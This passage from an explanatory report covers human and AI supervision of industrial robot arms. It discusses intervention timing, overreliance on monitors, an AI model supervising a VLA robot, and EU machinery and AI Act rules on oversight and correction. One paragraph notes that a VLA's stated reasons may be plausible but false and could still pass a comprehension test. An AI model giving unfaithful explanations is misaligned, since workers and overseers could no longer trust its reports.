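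Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They relied on obvious signs, such as the robot halting or being close to a wall. These signs probably led them to step in early because the robot sometimes hesitated before it was stuck, and novices mistook the hesitation for failure. Experienced people gave the robot more time to solve its own problems and stepped in when it explored inefficiently.

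After early help from novices, the robot explored about as much of the tunnel as it did alone, with no significant difference. It explored significantly more after help from the other groups. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, close to the experienced group's 6.8 and well above the middle group's 4.2, although only 19 of the 27 people gave a rating.

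These differences are probably less certain than the published statistics suggest. The experienced group was very small, and the analysis appears to treat the 108 missions as independent even though each person did four. The missions were also simulated, and nobody stood next to the robot. Waiting to take over only wastes time when the robot is in an empty tunnel, but a worker whose hand is between the panel and the frame should take over at the first sign of trouble.

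Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving novices clearer prompts and interrupting experts less. But the prompts would have to come from a monitor that detects failures, so a novice who waits for a prompt would not step in when the monitor misses a failure.

### Staying ready to take over

Supervisors can come to rely too much on a monitor that is usually right. In the example with 1,000 operations, one of the ten failures raises no alert, and a supervisor who has stopped watching will miss it. Displaying the robot's confidence may not prevent this. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which novices ignored such information.

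People also lose skills they don't use. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes how automation leaves the operator with the difficult cases while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. If the panel arm fails once in 10,000 lifts and a worker does 200 lifts a shift, they face a real failure about once every 50 shifts. A plant can provide some of the missing practice with rehearsed takeovers, preferably when the arm isn't carrying anything.

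Mode confusion means the person is wrong about what state the robot is in, including who controls it. Suppose the worker takes over to straighten the panel, then lets go of the switch to pick up a screw. If letting go returns control to the policy, the arm may start moving while the worker's fingers are near the frame. Releasing the switch should therefore put the arm into the waiting state, and only a separate command should restart the policy. Signalling a mode change helps, but people also need time to adjust, as in Vianello and colleagues' sawing experiment.

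When one person supervises several robots, false alarms also delay the response to real ones. Suppose a person looks after five robots, each operation takes a minute, and each alert takes two minutes to deal with. If the monitors raised only the 9 true alerts per 1,000 operations, at random times, about 7% of them would arrive while the person was busy with another robot. With the 50 false alerts as well, about 40% would. After that wait, the person still needs time to understand the problem, and they have just been thinking about a different robot. Jiang and colleagues cite work on how such switching increases errors and delays.

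### An AI model as the supervisor

A second AI model could do some of the monitoring. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present RoboHarness-Zero, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervises a VLA. By default, Astra checks the camera images after every eight seconds of motion. If the robot is making no progress, Astra first rewords the instruction. After two failed physical attempts, such as two missed grasps, it may control the robot directly for a limited time before returning control to the VLA. It may take over sooner if the robot drops an object or moves unsafely.

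The researchers ran 200 simulated household tasks with the VLA alone and with the AI supervisor. In a control run, software only repeated the original instruction every eight seconds.

| | Successes among the 115 tasks the VLA completed alone | Successes among the 85 it failed alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated instruction | 96 | 17 | 113 |
| AI supervisor | 104 | 37 | 141 |

The AI supervisor rescued 37 of the 85 failed tasks, or 44%. Some of the rescues may be luck, because 15 of those 37 tasks also succeeded in the control run. But 11 tasks that the VLA completed alone failed under supervision. The AI intervened in all 11 and took over the robot in nine. All 11 also failed in the control run, though, so the interventions may not have caused the failures.

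An AI supervisor has to be more careful with a better robot. If the VLA succeeds at a share b of tasks alone and the supervisor rescues a share s of the failures, the supervisor must preserve at least this share of the successes to avoid doing harm overall:

r = 1 − s · (1 − b) / b.

In this experiment, the robot succeeded 57.5% of the time on its own, and the supervisor rescued 43.5% of the attempts that would have failed. To break even, the supervisor had to preserve about 68% of the attempts that would have succeeded, and actually preserved 90%. With a robot that succeeds 95% of the time, a supervisor with the same rescue rate would have to preserve about 98%. Factory robots are closer to that case, so the overall gain in this experiment may not carry over to them.

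Only 20 of the 65 runs in which a person took over the robot succeeded, compared with 19 of the 31 in which the AI only reworded the instruction, although takeovers usually followed harder problems. In three of the failed runs, the AI missed a grasp and its software then kept the gripper closed, which prevented a second attempt. In five others, the VLA couldn't find or select its target once it had control again. A person who takes over could also leave the arm in a position from which the VLA can't continue, so they should watch the arm's first movements after giving control back.

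The AI supervisor was also slow, and waiting for its answers took up 87% of the running time. In *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal*, Zhan, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the scene keeps moving while an AI model is choosing an action. AI agents controlled two robot arms in 18 simulated tasks, such as turning off the heat before milk boils over or catching a falling cup. One of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, took an average of 12 to 131 seconds per decision, depending on the software around it. In tasks where the need to act arose without warning, the time available averaged 2.2 seconds.

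At normal speed, every AI agent scored 0%, while people who operated the arms remotely scored 85%. Even when the researchers counted only a hundredth of the computing time, the best agent reached 51%. But the comparison overstates how well people would do as supervisors. The operators had practised and were already in control when each task began, so they didn't have to look up from another screen, work out what was happening and take over.

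For the panel job, an AI supervisor could reword instructions or suggest another attempt while the arm is waiting. Like the arm's own plan, the supervisor should be allowed to slow or pause the arm but not to open the gripper or resume a lift. It would be too slow to help during the lift, so automatic protection and the worker at the panel have to deal with anything that happens within seconds.

The remote supervisor would then receive fewer but harder calls. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, 48 tasks failed both with and without the AI, and the AI had intervened in 46 of them. By the time the supervisor gets such a call, the AI may have changed the instruction twice, moved the arm and dropped a bracket. A camera image won't show most of that, so the alert should list what the AI has already tried.

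## What the law requires operators to see and control

From 20 January 2027, European law will set a minimum for what some robots have to communicate to their operators. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Its Annex III lists health and safety requirements that a machine has to meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service. These requirements bind manufacturers, including a plant that builds the panel station for its own use.

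Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that the Regulation covers robots without using the word. The Regulation's definition of "operator" is unusually broad and includes anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. A cleaner who wipes down a robot arm is therefore an operator, even without authority to command it.

### What the arm has to communicate

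Section 1.1.6 of Annex III applies to machines that have "intended fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can also operate with varying levels of autonomy. An arm that switches between leading and following but has no self-evolving behaviour isn't covered. Where relevant, a covered machine must respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures, and communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, such as "what it is going to do and why". Mahler notes that the machine must respond to people in general but communicate its plans only to operators, so a colleague walking past isn't entitled to know them.

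Manufacturers only have to take the rule into account, as one of seven ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. That and the words "where relevant" leave room to argue that a worker in the middle of a lift doesn't need a reason for the arm's actions. However, the word "planned" implies that the arm has to communicate before it moves.

Under two other principles on the list, which apply to every machine, manufacturers should avoid work rates set by the machine and monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. The second principle is hard to reconcile with any design that relies on a supervisor to watch for one failure in 10,000 lifts.

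### Limits, records and corrections

Section 1.2.1 adds three duties for the control systems of the same kind of machine:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
- It must allow the recording of data on how software-based safety systems reach their decisions, and someone must keep the data for a year.
- It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

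For every machine, the manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. In the earlier example, five pushes reduced to zero the weight on keeping the panel away from the worker's body. That learning would break the rule if nothing else protected the worker, but it would probably comply if the robot had a separate force limit that no push could change.

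The record would include a protective stop but not the fatigue formula used to assign the bracket job to the arm. Its only purpose is to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The worker blamed for a loose panel can't demand the record under this rule, although Mahler notes that other laws might require disclosure.

"Correct" could mean changing what the arm is doing now or repairing what it has learned. Mahler takes the first view and describes mechanisms to interrupt or correct harmful actions. A careful manufacturer would provide both, because restoring old weights doesn't free a trapped hand, and the robot keeps any bad behavior it has learned even after someone pushes the panel away.

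### Which control has priority

If a machine has several control positions, the Machinery Regulation requires that using one disables the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. When a remote supervisor takes over with a joystick, the worker's pedal must therefore stop responding, but the worker's stop button must still work.

The panel's authority table mostly fits this rule. It lets the supervisor pause the lift, which is a stop. But it also lets the supervisor slow the arm while the worker is in command, and slowing isn't a stop. On a strict reading, the plant would have to remove the right to slow the arm.

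It is less clear whether the panel is a control device when the worker steers by pushing it. Where a hazard is involved, a control device may take effect only through a deliberate action. If one device can do several things, the machine must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, require confirmation. Song and colleagues' robot, which interprets a push as one of five requests, would have difficulty meeting both requirements, because a worker who stumbles may pull the panel by accident and workers don't confirm their pushes. The manufacturer could reply that a push is contact between person and machine, which a different section covers. The Regulation doesn't define "control device", so this is open to argument.

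Emergency stops must work in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. They must supplement other safeguards, not replace them, so a manufacturer can't justify a fast arm just by adding an emergency stop. They must also stop the hazard as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A separate rule forbids a machine to drop a piece it is holding. An emergency stop that cut power to a suction gripper, making it drop a panel, would break both rules. The Regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, such as backing away from a trapped hand.

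### Whether known methods can meet the duties

The Regulation sets goals and mostly leaves the methods to technical standards. The tests in this table are suggestions, not official procedures.

| Duty | Possible method | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Communicate what comes next | A projected path, tone or vibration | Freeze the arm at random moments and ask workers where it was about to go |
| Communicate why | A decision trace for written rules; no reliable method for learned policies | Change only the stated cause and check whether the action changes |
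| Stay in the movement space | Position limits in a separate safety controller | Command the arm to leave the space at full speed and load |
| Stay within the task | A list of permitted actions for each step | Give wrong, ambiguous and malicious instructions |
| Record safety decisions | A log of readings, active limits and stops | Trigger a stop and have an outsider work out the cause from the log |
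| Allow correction at all times | Yielding to a push; a pause command | Intervene at random moments, including during a network failure |
| One control position at a time | An interlock | Use two positions at once |

Most of these are ordinary engineering. Storage isn't a serious obstacle either. A safety controller that records 40 four-byte values a thousand times a second produces about 4.6 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift, or 1.2 terabytes in 250 shifts.

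The movement space is easier to enforce than the task. An arm can stay inside its space and still drop the panel by opening its gripper too early. Mahler adds that users often choose the tasks and the space themselves and change them frequently, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to define either in advance.

The duty to explain why a robot acts is the hardest to meet. When an arm slows down under a written rule, Xu and colleagues' trace can supply the reason. For a VLA, the text available as an explanation may be plausible but false. Annex III requires the communication to be comprehensible but doesn't expressly require it to be faithful. A robot that gives false reasons could therefore pass a test that only measures whether workers understand them.

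The Regulation also sets no pass mark. If a standard required 95% confidence that at least 95% of workers understand a signal, 59 randomly chosen workers would all have to answer correctly, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Many of the user studies of robots that adapt to people or learn from them had fewer than 30 participants.

Correction "at all times" may be difficult with a vision-language-action (VLA) model that finishes a one-second chunk of actions before it accepts new input. A force controller that yields to the operator within milliseconds would help, as long as the policy doesn't command the robot to move against the operator's correction.

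### What counts as self-evolving

The special duties on communication, task limits, records and correction all depend on "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation doesn't define. The narrow reading covers only machines that keep learning in use, while the broad one also covers models whose parameters are fixed after training.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for the broad reading. It says the risk comes from learned behaviour that is complex and hard to predict, no matter when it was learned. Intertek sells AI assessments and would gain customers if this reading prevailed, but the argument has some support. According to Mahler, recital 54 justifies the stricter rules by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A model with fixed parameters can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

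The wording fits the narrow reading better. Recital 12 of the Machinery Regulation describes machinery that "can learn to perform new actions". Annex III requires the risk assessment to cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution over its lifecycle, as far as the manufacturer can foresee them at the time of sale, and a model with fixed parameters doesn't evolve after the sale. But the stated purpose partly supports the other reading, so a manufacturer can't be sure which one an authority would apply.

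According to the European Parliament's *Revision of the Machinery Directive (REFIT)*, only six categories of machinery must be assessed by an outside body. Two of them are safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning, have self-evolving behaviour and ensure a safety function. For a built-in system, the assessment covers only that system, not the whole robot.

Here is what each reading would mean for the panel arm, assuming it can operate with varying autonomy:

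| Part of the arm | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| VLA with fixed parameters, limited by conventional safety functions | No special duties | Special duties, but no mandatory outside assessment |
| Policy that changes its weights after a push | Special duties, but no mandatory outside assessment | The same |
| Neural network with fixed parameters that detects people and triggers protective stops | Ordinary rules for devices that detect people | Special duties and mandatory outside assessment |
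| The same network, but still learning in use | Special duties and mandatory outside assessment | The same |

The narrow reading would, oddly, require an arm that adjusts two readable weights after a push to communicate its reasons, but not a VLA with billions of fixed parameters. A manufacturer could also avoid the special duties by fixing the parameters and releasing a new version every month, which might surprise the worker more than gradual learning. Even under this reading, the arm that keeps a running estimate of each worker's pace would be a borderline case.

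The broad reading would cover many more products, and outside assessors would have to judge behaviour that nobody can test in every situation. Intertek describes proving a machine's changing behaviour as a challenge. For safety functions, the broad reading still seems the better policy, because failing to detect a person is equally dangerous whether or not the network is still learning.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

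The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
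- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Stopping in a safe state matters most at the control panel, since a stop that drops the load isn't safe. Reversing an output makes more sense for a decision on paper than for a robot arm that has already dropped its load.

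Article 14 would apply to less of the arm than its wording suggests. Mahler explains that an AI system in a machine is high-risk under this route only if it is a safety component and the machinery rules require an outside assessment. That could include the network that detects people, but generally not the VLA that decides where the panel goes. The oversight duty therefore applies to a component that acts within milliseconds, too fast for a person to review each decision. In practice, oversight would have to mean that the worker can tell when the detector isn't working and can then stop the arm.

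Software on the robot can also fall under the AI Act independently of machinery law. The Act lists systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour or personal traits as high-risk. A trained model that estimates a worker's fatigue and reassigns the bracket job might qualify, and the duties for this group start on 2 December 2027. Mahler also notes that the Act prohibits emotion recognition at work, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A robot could break that ban if it inferred a worker's aggression from their face or voice to supply the kind of score that Yusuf and colleagues propose.

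### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but hardly any of them apply directly to products in Section B, whose own laws must contain equivalent rules.

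The European Commission must therefore add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it adopts under powers from the European Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 14 of the AI Act hasn't changed, and the new requirements must reflect it, along with the Act's other technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

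The argument for the move is that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess an AI component under one law and the complete machine under another (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). This benefit is probably smaller than it sounds, because Mahler had already described a single assessment procedure that followed machinery law and included the AI Act's requirements. The overlap was more in the requirements themselves. For example, the AI Act requires manufacturers to keep logs of events for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation requires a year for data on safety decisions. Putting both in one text could remove such differences.

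The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues in an article for Social Europe that the move weakens protection, at least for now. The article describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, with no record to help the driver find out why. The ETUC fears a regulatory gap until August 2028 and weaker rules afterwards.

Moving machinery out of Section A did not create that gap. The Digital Omnibus also set 2 August 2028 as the starting date for high-risk AI in the products that stayed in Section A, so the AI Act would not have protected the forklift driver any earlier if machinery had stayed there. The postponement did delay workers' protection by a year, because the duties were originally due in August 2027.

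But the move adds a different risk. In Section A, the duties would have started automatically. Now they start only if the Commission adopts the delegated act and neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. The Omnibus sets a deadline but no fallback if the Commission misses it. Until the duties start, manufacturers can use AI Act standards to show that they comply with machinery law, but the ETUC is right that a standard can't create a duty that the law doesn't contain.

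From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's duties on task limits, recording and correction will apply to self-evolving machines. The Regulation also protects safety software against tampering, so the ETUC goes too far when it says the Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It does lack comparable rules on training data quality and bias. If "self-evolving" is read narrowly, a forklift detector with fixed parameters would escape the special duties. It could also fall outside the high-risk category, which depends on a mandatory outside assessment. The unsettled definition may therefore matter more to the driver than the change of section.

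The ETUC also worries that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as the forklift brake. The new definition excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency, but it expressly includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the brake qualifies.

A more serious loss, which the article doesn't mention, is that the delegated act doesn't have to reflect Article 26 of the AI Act. Article 26 requires those who use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system. Other European laws already require safety training and consultation at work, but they don't specifically require that the person overseeing the AI has the authority to overrule it. A manufacturer could then provide a good override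 that the plant doesn't allow its workers to use.

### The United States and China

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 puts the main duty on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The federal rule on machine guarding also requires guards or other methods to protect operators and other employees in the area. Neither text requires a robot to communicate its plans or record its decisions.

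China's Work Safety Law also relies heavily on employers' duties, including the duty to inform workers of dangers at their workplace. It lets workers stop work or leave in an emergency that directly threatens their safety, and forbids employers to cut their pay or dismiss them for doing so. The European Machinery Regulation has no such protection because it covers machine design, while other European laws cover workers' rights. Both machine design and job protection matter to a worker beside the panel arm, who might not press the stop button if they feared losing pay for it.
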